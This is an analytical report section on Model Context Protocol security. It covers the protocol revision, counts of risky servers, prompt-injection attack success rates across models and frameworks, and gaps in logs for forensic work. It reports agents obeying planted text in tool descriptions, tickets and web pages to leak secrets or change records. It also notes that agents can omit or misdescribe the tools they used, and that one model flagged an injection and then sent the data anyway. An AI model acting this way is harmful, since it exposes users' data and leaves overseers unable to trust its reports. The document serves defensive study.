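As long as sampling remains, a server may make requests of the host only while processing a request from that host. Earlier versions only recommended this. The server now answers a tool call with a list of what it needs, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) says a user is therefore "never prompted out of nowhere". The rule would not have stopped Unit 42's file write, because the user had asked for a summary and the server sent its request while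 producing it.

Servers can use the same mechanism to ask the user for confirmation before they act. Supabase had wanted this but could not easily offer it before, because its server keeps no open session. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, gives the example of confirming a query that would delete data. Of all the changes, this one could do the most to prevent unintended actions, since the server can ask even if the user has told the host to run calls automatically. It works only if the server asks about the right actions and the host passes the question to a person. A hostile server would have no reason to ask. In the Supabase test, the agent leaked the tokens by adding a row, so a server that asked only about deletions would not have asked for confirmation.

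Requests to remote servers must now also carry the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the main message. A company's gateway can read the header and block particular tools, such as one that deletes files, without examining the whole request. Blocking tools by name would be less useful with Supabase's server, where the agent used SQL queries for both the harmless listing and the leak.

### Session state, logging and authorisation

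The revision also removed sessions. Previously, a server could give a client a session identifier to send with every request. A server that needs to connect several calls, for example to keep track of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier called a handle, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls.

This moves the identifier into the model's context, where planted text can influence how the agent uses it. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read or insert a handle can exploit it. This is true if the server treats possession of the handle as proof of permission. The specification recommends that servers with a login system check the caller's authority on every call, which would make a stolen handle useless to a stranger. But the recommendation isn't binding, and the check doesn't help if an agent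 uses the wrong one of its own user's handles.

The revision deprecates the logging feature, which let servers send diagnostic messages to the client. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the documentation for its Python software, says that "nothing in-protocol replaces it" and directs developers to ordinary logging. The revision also standardises the names of tracing identifiers, which let a company follow one tool call from the host through the server to the systems behind it. Tracing could help someone investigate an unintended action but would not prevent one. The specification still only recommends that clients log tool use for audits.

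Most of the authorisation changes concern identity. When a login service's response includes its name, the client must now check that name against the service it expected. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. These rules make it harder for one service to impersonate another. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation fund that holds MCP, describes the changes as clarifying trust relationships between systems. The changes would not have affected the GitHub or Supabase agent, because each used its own user's valid credential.

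One provision lets a server use authorisation to limit unintended actions, by listing only the tools that the user's credential permits. If a company gives an agent a credential for reading tickets, the server can leave the tool for updating them off the list, so the model never sees it. The protection still depends on the company choosing a narrow credential, as it would have in the GitHub case.

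### Whether the revision moves duties to developers

*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, argues that developers and operators increasingly have to make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce. The three work for Akamai, which sells protection for such systems, and wrote before the specification's final release. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, makes the same criticism.

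Each server's developer now has to design handles for session state and check who is using them. When a server pauses to ask a question, it may also give the client a record of the unfinished work to send back with the answer. Some developers will get the check for tampering with this record wrong, because the specification includes a warning to do the check but, as Zavodchik and colleagues point out, doesn't prescribe a method.

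The criticism applies less well to consent, because the protocol's November 2025 overview already left enforcement to developers. On unsolicited requests, the July revision instead turned a recommendation into a requirement, and Zavodchik and colleagues credit it with reducing that risk.

The 2025 overview of the Model Context Protocol told users to approve every sampling request explicitly. A June 2026 draft of the new overview no longer lists sampling, and that instruction was removed along with it. The separate page on sampling still recommends human review, so users whose hosts keep the feature depend on those hosts to follow the recommendation.

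The maintainers already publish tests for compliance with the specification. Without claiming to control what happens inside a host, they could also require hosts to ask users before sending destructive calls, and test whether hosts do so. Hosts that run unattended would need an exception, and users could still approve carelessly. But a host with no approval step, like most of the applications in *When Neither Side Confirms*, could no longer claim full compliance by default.

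## How many tool sets are exposed and how often agents comply

Server counts measure how many public tool sets include something that a planted instruction could misuse, while agent tests measure how often an agent follows such an instruction after reading it. Writing about MCP security often conflates the two. Multiplying them does not give a company's risk, because neither measures how often outsiders plant text where that company's agents will read it.

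### Risky tools on public servers

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 1,360 MCP servers offering 12,230 tools. They found the servers through two public catalogues and an open-source list, and kept only those packaged to run directly on a user's computer.

The researchers looked for three capabilities, which correspond closely to Willison's lethal trifecta. A language model used tool descriptions to pick out tools that seemed to have at least one of them, and three reviewers checked its answers, which produced 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had Cursor run the candidates and checked the logs for evidence that each tool had fetched, read or sent the data. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7 per cent of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2 per cent of all servers).

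| Capability | Example | Tools | Servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetching text from outside sources | Opening a web page | 487 | 128 |
| Reading private data | Opening a local file | 406 | 155 |
| Sending or publishing text | Sending an email | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three | | 2 | 2 |

Most of the candidates dropped out in the second stage, but they may still be unsafe. About 30 per cent of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily open, for example because the service required a credit card or a company login. Others needed a database or other software, and several did not run reliably. The reviewers had agreed with 85.5 per cent of the model's first-stage labels, so mislabelling explains little of the drop. The confirmed figure is therefore closer to a minimum. It probably leaves out many servers for business systems, which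 are the most likely to require a company account.

The count also weights obscure and popular servers equally. Of the 370 servers with a confirmed tool, 82 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of developer interest.

### What the count leaves out

Zhao and colleagues studied the loss of private data, so their three categories do not match the three kinds of tool that cause unintended actions. Their category for sending or publishing text covers external-communication tools and some write tools, such as one that creates an issue in a project tracker. But a tool that only deletes records from a company's own database fits none of their categories, so they would not count it. Process-execution tools have no category of their own, and they count one such tool under all three. The 27.2 per cent is therefore not the share of servers through which an agent could damage a company's records.

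Few servers combine the capabilities. Only nine had more than one, and two had all three. (The paper's breakdown adds up to 368 servers, not 370, which makes no practical difference.)

Even so, a count of two servers with all three capabilities looks too low. An ordinary email server that reads and sends messages has all three, because an incoming message is both private and written by someone else. Yet the study classifies only three of its 54 communication and email servers as fetching outside text. Willison had also pointed out that GitHub's and Supabase's servers each have all three capabilities.

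Users can combine servers themselves. The researchers tested ten sets of three popular tools, nine of which combined tools from different servers, in Cursor configured to run tool calls automatically. With nine of the ten sets, private data left the machine in at least one of ten trials.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) counts bugs in MCP software. A search of a public vulnerability database for records up to February 2026 found 119 that mentioned MCP. Only 24 passed the paper's checks, mainly because the abbreviation has other meanings. In 18 of the 24, the software had failed to check its input properly. Developers can repair such bugs, and an attacker can exploit many of them without a language model. The GitHub and Supabase demonstrations would not appear in this count, because neither relied on a bug in the server.

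### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. Readers need to know what the researchers counted as an attempt and as a success to interpret the rate.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten tool sets, running each one ten times. Data left the machine at least once with nine of the ten sets (90 per cent), but the attack succeeded in only 36 of the 100 trials. The first rate is higher because the attacker had ten tries at each set, and a rate counted this way can only stay level or rise as the number of tries grows.

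### Eighteen models in twelve setups

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that handles the exchange between a model and its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether frameworks add any protection. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 setups (11 frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's API), for a total of 9,720 combinations.

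In each one, the agent received a harmless request from its user. It had access to a legitimate server, a hostile server, and a folder containing a fake secret. Text from the hostile server could reach the model in three places:

- the tool's description, which the model reads when it decides what to do
- the input schema, whose notes on each argument the model reads as it fills in a call
- the tool's response, which the model reads after the call.

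Of the 45 scenarios, 26 used the tool description. The paper's main group of attacks, which works through descriptions, succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time. The main results group the other attacks by technique, without comparable totals for schemas or responses, so they don't show which of the three is the most dangerous.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict, or 22.9 per cent. The evidence of harm was strongest in 255 cases (2.8 per cent of the verdicts), where the researchers' own server received the secret. In another 487, the server received a request without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a call it should not have made, but nothing reached the server.

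The 2.8 per cent understates the danger, because in 1,067 of those 1,371 cases the agent had called a tool on the hostile server. In this test the tool only recorded the call, but a real attacker could have built it to do more. The 22.9 per cent, however, includes 290 cases in which the agent read the secret file but sent nothing, which is an unintended action but not a theft.

### Why the model mattered more than the framework

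Attack success rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro. The rate was 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 44.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's newer models had much lower rates than its older ones, but the rate for Mistral Large doubled from 21.6 per cent in version 2 to 43.7 per cent in version 3.

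Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those failures it identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. A warning in an agent's output therefore doesn't prove that the agent refused.

Nine of the twelve setups had rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. These included the direct connection, which has no framework, at 25.3 per cent. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the frameworks' code and found that none deliberately checked tool descriptions for planted instructions.

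The three exceptions have more ordinary causes. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6 per cent because it refuses two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. AG2's rate was 4.6 per cent because it seldom completed the outgoing calls the models requested. The rate for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, was 34.4 per cent.

Averages over all the models hide some larger differences. Among the nine similar setups, Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1's did not vary. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference in a smaller test of host applications, where GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex and in none of 15 in Cline.

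Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is meant to pass on the server's information unchanged. The maintainers of MCP's developer software said that hosts should review tool calls. Microsoft, replying about AutoGen, a framework outside the main test, said that an attacker would already have to control the server and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. This describes AutoGen fairly but fits poorly with Microsoft's own invoice scenario, in which the company had trusted the hostile server.

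The researchers also built a simple scanner for tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions. That is much weaker than Workloft's result of 20 out of 20 on its own samples.

The study's design limits how far its rates apply. Every scenario assumes that the user has already connected a hostile server. The researchers confirmed only data theft, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would corrupt or delete a record. They also drew the scenarios from published techniques and used the same ones on every model. A low rate might therefore mean that a model has learned to recognise familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues suspect the same of current defences generally.

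### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions that spring and winter, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer. The attacks aimed to destroy data and make unauthorised payments as well as steal data.

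With 15 attempts allowed per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had its safeguards on, but the card does not state whether Sol did too, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

Gray Swan's tests are not entirely independent of the companies whose models they test. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote a paper describing one of its public competitions, along with researchers from British and American government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

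OpenAI also ran its own automated attacks, which placed malicious instructions in outside content. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of them and Sol resisted 96.23 per cent. OpenAI has stopped reporting two older prompt-injection tests because recent models do too well on them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol's failures were concentrated in indirect attacks, which succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.05 per cent for instructions typed directly by a user.

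Anthropic reported even lower rates for Claude Opus 5 in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios that used Anthropic's browser agent. This result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent on similar scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has run later tests, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has its own section on prompt injection.

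A low attack success rate can be due largely to safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that screen for attacks. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests of Opus 4.5, improved safeguards lowered the rate from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. A company that uses the same model through another host may not get the same safeguards.

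OpenAI's card also reports unintended actions that occur without planted text. Agents were tested in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rates were 8.0 and 3.0 per cent. Astra took no destructive actions in either condition, but it made some unauthorised transactions. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so everyday rates should be lower.

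### From one exposure to a hundred

A low success rate can still be a serious risk for an agent that meets many attacks. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of following a planted instruction each time it reads one. It then has a 99 per cent chance of resisting once. If the exposures are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next, the probability of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one success for the attacker is therefore:

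1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63 per cent.

With an attack success rate of p, the chance of at least one success in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Only exposures to planted instructions count towards n, so reading 100 ordinary support tickets adds nothing to it.

Real exposures are not independent, partly because the same text tends to have the same effect on the same system. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole experiment twice, and 93.5 per cent of the combinations received the same verdict both times. If every combination had been equally likely to fail, at 22.9 per cent per run, only about 65 per cent would have matched.

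In an extreme case, 1 per cent of planted texts always work on a certain agent and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 1 per cent. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of any success, because the repeats add nothing. With 100 different texts, each picked at random, the chance is 63 per cent again. But if the repeated text is one that works, it works all 100 times. A company whose agents all use the same model and settings might therefore go a long time without an incident and then have many at once.

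Tests with repeated attempts show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against Opus 4.5, released in 2025, of 4.7 per cent with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. Assuming independence works tolerably for a few attempts but badly for many, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

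The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the next one, so p may rise over successive attempts. It can also rise for everyone at once, for example when an administrator turns off approval prompts or a developer releases a less resistant version of the model.

### Why rates from different tests cannot be ranked

Claude Opus 4.8 has at least three published attack success rates: 1.5 per cent in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, 5.5 per cent within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, and 7.03 per cent on a single attempt in the coding environment without safeguards. The single-attempt rate is the highest, even though more attempts should help the attacker. The coding test used software that adapts its attacks to the model, while Shaikh and Montaruli used a fixed set.

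Compliance also varies with the setting. VentureBeat reported earlier that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it controlled a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time.

Two models can rank in opposite orders in different tests. In Zhao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none of 75. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, attacks succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 14.5 per cent against Sonnet 4.5. Zhao and colleagues put the planted text in a web page, while Shaikh and Montaruli put most of theirs in tool descriptions. The models may have different weaknesses, or one model's training may have included more attacks like those in one of the tests.

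For the same reason, Opus 5's 2.0 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent do not prove that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Both rates come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts, but a fair comparison would also need the same attacks and equivalent safeguards. Rates from the earlier cases are even harder to compare, because Tenet's 85 per cent has an uncertain denominator, Forever Security's 90 per cent comes from a test in which the agent was already working in the wrong folder, and Maloyan and Namiot's 52.8 per cent comes from much older models.

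A company choosing between two models needs results from one test that includes both, preferably with the tools and approval settings its own agents will use. It should also check whether the test covers changes to records as well as leaks.

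## What the logs show afterwards and what they leave out

Researchers who measure attack success rates know what text they planted and record every call the agent makes. A company that suspects a real incident starts with a changed record or a strange message that someone noticed, and an investigator has to work back to the cause.

A common claim is that unintended actions by agents leave little forensic trace. This is mostly wrong about the effects of an action and closer to right about its cause. The changed record or sent message usually survives, and often the planted text does too, but the investigator may have nothing that connects them. There are four possible gaps:

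- The software kept no log of the tool call.
- The host, the server and the outside service each kept part of the record, with nothing to join the parts.
- The logs show the action under the user's own valid identity.
- The logs show the action but not what led the agent to take it.

### What usually survives

Most of the public cases left plenty of evidence. In the GitHub test, the planted issue and the pull request that leaked the salary were ordinary posts, each with an author and a timestamp. In the Supabase test, the attacker's ticket contained both the planted text and the stolen tokens. The WhatsApp agent sent its message through the user's own account, where sent messages normally stay in the chat history.

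Agents can also leave detailed traces on the computer where they run. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk taken before and after each action. They found transcripts of whole sessions, with the user's messages, the model's reasoning and the tool calls. They also found earlier versions of the agent's settings, which could help investigate an attack on a configuration file. An investigator may know more about an agent's edit than about a person's, because people seldom write down their reasoning before changing a record. The study covers one version of one assistant, and other hosts may keep fewer records.

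If another company hosts the model, that company may have further records. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for AI forensics, notes that model providers typically keep usage and billing records and may also log requests and responses. A billing record could show that the model ran at a certain time, but not which ticket it changed.

The agent's own answer to the user is much weaker evidence. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test system for MCP servers, records the protocol's messages because agents can omit or misdescribe the tools they used.

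### One edit in three logs

Suppose the support worker's assistant has raised the priority of ticket 4127, as in the first example, and a manager asks the next day why the ticket moved ahead of others. The host, the ticket server and the database all kept logs. The server connects to the database through its own account.

| Log | What it contains | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database | At 10:02:14, the ticket server's account changed the priority of ticket 4127 from normal to high | The worker, the agent and the reason |
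| Ticket server | At 10:02:13, the worker's account made a valid call to the updating tool for ticket 4127 | The worker's request and the text the model had read |
| Host | The request for a summary, the customer's message and both tool calls | The old priority, and any identifier shared with the other logs |

The database log shows the manager only that the ticket system changed the ticket. The server's log attributes the edit to the worker, who truthfully denies making it. Only the host's log contains both the request for a summary and the customer's sentence about priority.

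The manager can match the three logs by time and ticket number if only one conversation involved the ticket that morning. This becomes guesswork if several workers' assistants read the same ticket, or if the systems' clocks differ by a few seconds. The following fields would remove most of it:

| Field | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| A task identifier, created with the worker's request and stored with every later call and change | Which conversation produced the edit? |
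| A call identifier, with the old and new values | Which call made the change, and what should the company restore? |
| Separate identities for the worker, the agent and the server | Did the worker make the call, or did the agent make it for them? |
| The approval decision | Did a person see the call, or did a setting let it through? |
| An identifier, author and exact version for each text in the context | What had the model read, and who wrote it? |
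| The version of each tool description | Could a poisoned description have caused the call? |

With these fields, the manager could trace the database row to the call, then to the conversation and the customer's message. They would know that the worker asked only for a summary and that the model had read the customer's sentence before the edit. This is strong evidence of injection, though it doesn't prove that the sentence caused the edit.

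### When the software kept no log

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA says that many MCP implementations "either omit logging entirely or record only minimal operational metadata", because the specification leaves the details to developers. Such metadata might show that someone called the ticket server at 10:02, but not which ticket the call changed. The agency gives no count, so "many" is its own judgement.

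The NSA recommends that organisations record:

- every tool call and model call, with its exact parameters
- the identities involved
- a sequence of actions that investigators can follow across sessions
- information about the source of web requests, where available
- hashes of results, where feasible
- warning signs such as malformed requests and failed authorisation.

It also advises sending these records to the organisation's existing security monitoring, so that staff can look for unexpected calls.

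In the ticket example, the parameters would show the new priority, and an investigator could use the identities to trace the change to the worker. The parameters of a model call arguably include its whole context, in which case the log would also contain the planted sentence. A hash of the ticket could confirm that a saved copy matches what the agent received, but nobody can recover the text from it. The list also omits whether a person approved the call, so an investigator could not tell a careless approval from a setting that skipped the approval prompt.

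*MCP-38* lists missing logs as a separate threat. In one scenario, auditors ask a regulated company how its AI systems handled data, and the company discovers that its MCP components never recorded their tool calls. The catalogue recommends routing calls through a gateway that logs them and keeping the logs in a central, signed store. A gateway is especially useful with servers run by other companies, because the customer can't change what those servers log. But the gateway normally receives only the tool calls and their results, so the host still has to record the user's request and the rest of the context.

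Missing logs also make it harder to judge how common these attacks are, because a company without them may have nothing to report.

### Logs that nobody could join

A company can log every tool call and still be unable to answer an auditor's question. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identity of people applying for consumer credit. The agents used MCP tools to fetch credit-bureau data, verify documents and look up the lender's policies. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give reasons that accurately describe what it considered, so an auditor had to be able to start from an applicant's case and find the checks behind the decision.

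At first, internal auditors could not reliably reconstruct the chain of tool calls for a case. Guda and colleagues report that the tool logs were adequate for debugging but did not contain the case identifier used in the lender's main records. The team then required every tool call to carry the identifier and stored it with each response. After that change, auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case from the identifier alone.

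The team had to modify, retest and revalidate every existing tool to make the change. Guda and colleagues conclude that developers need to design for audits before they build a tool. The tracing identifiers that MCP standardised in July 2026 should make this easier if both the host and the server record them.

This account covers a single deployment, and its records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the details. It also describes an ordinary audit, not an attack. But someone investigating an injection needs the same link between a business record and the agent's calls, and at short notice.

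Logs need an identifier for each task as well as each case, because several conversations may concern one customer. Even a perfect list of the calls made for a case doesn't show which text led to them.

The problem is harder when an agent moves information between unrelated services. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that nothing traces data flows between a user's connected servers. One service may then log an ordinary read while another logs an ordinary write, and the two appear together only in the host.

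### Actions under a valid identity

The ticket server's log correctly attributes the edit to the worker's account, because the assistant used that account. But the entry looks the same as if the worker had made the edit by hand. Tenet's fake error reports caused the same problem, since every step used a real developer's authority. A company that checks only the account name may blame an employee for something they neither did nor wanted.

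Some systems record even less. According to the NSA, MCP lets developers decide whether to tie a session to an identity, so access to data can be untraceable. In the credit system, the agents initially used service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person. These accounts had far more access than any single task required. A log entry under a shared service account avoids implicating an employee but doesn't show whose request the agent was working on.

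Recording the agent and the user separately would solve this part of the problem, because the log would show that the assistant made the edit while working for a particular worker. The investigator would still have to decide whether the worker wanted the edit. For Gruber and Hilgert, the central question in such investigations is how an agent's actions differ from what its user requested, knew or intended.

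Even detailed records may not show whether a run was an incident. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied fixed rules about authorisation to saved records of 694 agent runs in a simulated bank, many of them with planted text. The rules classified 23 runs as incidents and 394 as harmless, but left 277 (40 per cent) unresolved. A human investigator might resolve more of these by asking the user, who may remember something that isn't in any log.

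Valid identities also make unintended actions harder to notice. Errico and colleagues warn that logging may not detect an attack that resembles legitimate use. Logs are therefore more useful for investigating a particular edit that someone already suspects than for detecting one that nobody suspects.

### From the action back to the planted text

Provenance is a record of which inputs led to which action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. The customer's sentence influenced the change of priority but gave no good reason for it. An ordinary log lists events in order but records neither relationship, so the investigator has to infer how the events are connected.

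Investigators usually rely mainly on the trajectory log, an agent's own record of requests, reasoning, tool calls and results. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) shows how much such a log can omit. In its main example, the open-source program GPT-Researcher produced a report containing false information. An analyst used the trajectory log to rule out both a model error and manipulated web pages, so the likely cause was a poisoned document in the program's knowledge base.

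But the log did not record the individual function calls inside the program, so the analyst could not tell from it which call had brought the document in. The source code contained 1,895 calls through which outside content might have entered. The log let the analyst exclude only 377 of them, leaving 1,518 to inspect by hand.

Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool that analyses an application's source code and lets an analyst search it by purpose, such as for code that reads the knowledge base. It identified the correct entry point in all eight incidents they studied, across five applications. If the program had also logged what it passed to the call at that entry point, the analyst could have named the exact file to remove. Developers often omit such details because they can't predict which calls will matter, or turn off complete logging because it slows the program or exposes private data.

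Origin covers programs whose developers have fixed the order of the steps, not agents that choose their own tools, so its numbers don't describe a typical MCP agent. Such an agent should be easier to investigate in one respect, because each tool call is a separate message that the host can record. The log can then show which tool returned the planted text, but not what happened inside the server.

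*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the agents that Origin leaves out. The tool starts from a suspicious call, such as the deletion of a file, and goes back to the user's last request before that call. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which result led to which later call, and compares each call with what the request authorised. The tool then follows the unauthorised calls backwards until it reaches text that came from outside.

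The researchers tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 from each of two datasets. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact point where the planted text entered in 94.17 per cent of attacks. On average, 93.56 per cent of the calls in a reconstructed chain belonged to the attack, and the chain included about 90 per cent of the attack's calls. In a smaller comparison, the general-purpose agents Codex and OpenClaw found the entry point in the same logs only about 70 per cent of the time.

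These results depend on unusually complete logs. AgentTracer needs the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and every tool call and result, and it assumes that nobody has altered them. On a separate set of 100 attacks, linking the calls by time alone, without using the reasoning, reduced its accuracy in finding the entry point from 91 to 74 per cent. A company whose host stores only tool calls can probably expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

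The main test also included only attacks that had worked, so it doesn't show how often AgentTracer would attribute an agent's ordinary mistake to planted text. In a partial check on 100 logs without injections, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps as unauthorised. It also doesn't track what a program does after the agent starts it. In Tenet's case, it might have traced the command back to the fake error report, but it could not have shown which files the program read.

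### Correct guesses about an agent's sources

An agent could instead name its sources as it works. Yun and colleagues asked their agent to list, before each tool call, the inputs it was relying on. In one saved run, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing an input called "in-3". That label is useful only with a table showing that "in-3" was the bill.

Two language models read the logs of 64 runs and were asked which records the agent had cited. In 28 of the runs, the question could not be answered without the table, so the correct response when it was missing was to say that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of the 28, and 22 of those answers happened to be right. An investigator with the same logs could not have told the correct guesses from the four wrong ones.

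When the researchers supplied the table, Sonnet gave 24 answers that the evidence supported, and its unsupported answers fell to four. The other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from 21 unsupported answers to five. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up the labels handled all 64 cases correctly, including those where it had to decline to answer. For this kind of question, a company is better off keeping the table and using a simple program than asking a language model to interpret the logs.

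The researchers used a simulated bank and removed the tables themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack those tables. A citation shows only what the agent named as its source. In a separate set of tests, planted text led to four incidents, and each time the agent's list of sources for its first harmful call omitted that text.

Repeating the task with and without the suspect text can also be inconclusive. Yun and colleagues had one suitable incident and ran the task twice with the text and twice without it. The harmful action did not recur even with the text, so they could not tell whether removing it made a difference. An investigator may need many repetitions and the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired by then.

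### Whether an outsider can trust the record

An investigator also has to decide whether the log is accurate. The program that runs the agent, which researchers often call a harness, normally writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they surveyed reported any protection against tampering.

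One well-known protection is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match, which reveals the tampering. But a hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness falsify its log. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28.

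A log can also be incomplete even when no one meant to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops replies that contain an argument it won't accept. At least one of these happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so the logs lacked no actions, but they did lack evidence of what the model had tried to do, which could matter when judging whether planted text had misled it. Such gaps were less common across five harnesses, where the researchers judged that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader.

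Careful reading does not reliably find these problems. Three language models read the logs of coding tasks and, in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, correctly identified the fault the agent had been working on. The researchers then altered one entry in each of 115 logs. The model that best distinguished altered logs from untouched ones noticed 49 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the untouched logs. Human readers, judging in groups of three, noticed 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent.

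Dai and colleagues propose a second record, written by a separate program that the harness does not control. This record contains everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with the programs started and files changed on the computer. A script then compares it with the harness's log. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 untouched logs. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules set beforehand also flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs. The researchers reduced this to one by adding exceptions after seeing the logs.

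The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a controlled environment. An agent that uses remote MCP servers changes records on other companies' computers, where the second program can't observe the result. A company would need to log the traffic to those servers as well.

A second record would help settle a dispute about whether an agent made a particular call. It would add less in a case like the altered ticket, where the host's operator has no reason to falsify the log and an accurate log would already contain the customer's sentence and the edit. Most companies would gain more by first making sure their ordinary logs contain the request, the text the model read and a shared identifier.

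### Privacy, cost and the secrets that logs hold

The logs most useful for explaining an unintended action are also the most sensitive. Investigators can't explain the ticket edit unless the log includes the customer's message. A full log of the Supabase test would include the stolen tokens, because a query returned them to the agent. If the GitHub user had followed the NSA's advice to record exact parameters, the log would contain the leaked salary. The OpenClaw assistant that Gruber and Hilgert studied stored its transcripts in the same directory as its login credentials.

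One remedy is to remove sensitive details before the model reads them. The credit system that Guda and colleagues describe extracted only the fields it needed from each applicant's documents and replaced personal details with placeholders. The lender kept the key to the placeholders in its own systems. A log of what the model read would then contain much less personal data. But the model also had less information, so some unusual cases went to human reviewers.

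Removing details only from the log is riskier for an investigation, because the filter may delete the sentence that misled the agent. A company could instead put identifiers, times and hashes in a general log that many employees can search, and the full text in a restricted log that only investigators can open. Neither log should contain credentials. Investigators need to know which key the agent exposed so that the company can cancel it, but they don't need the key itself.

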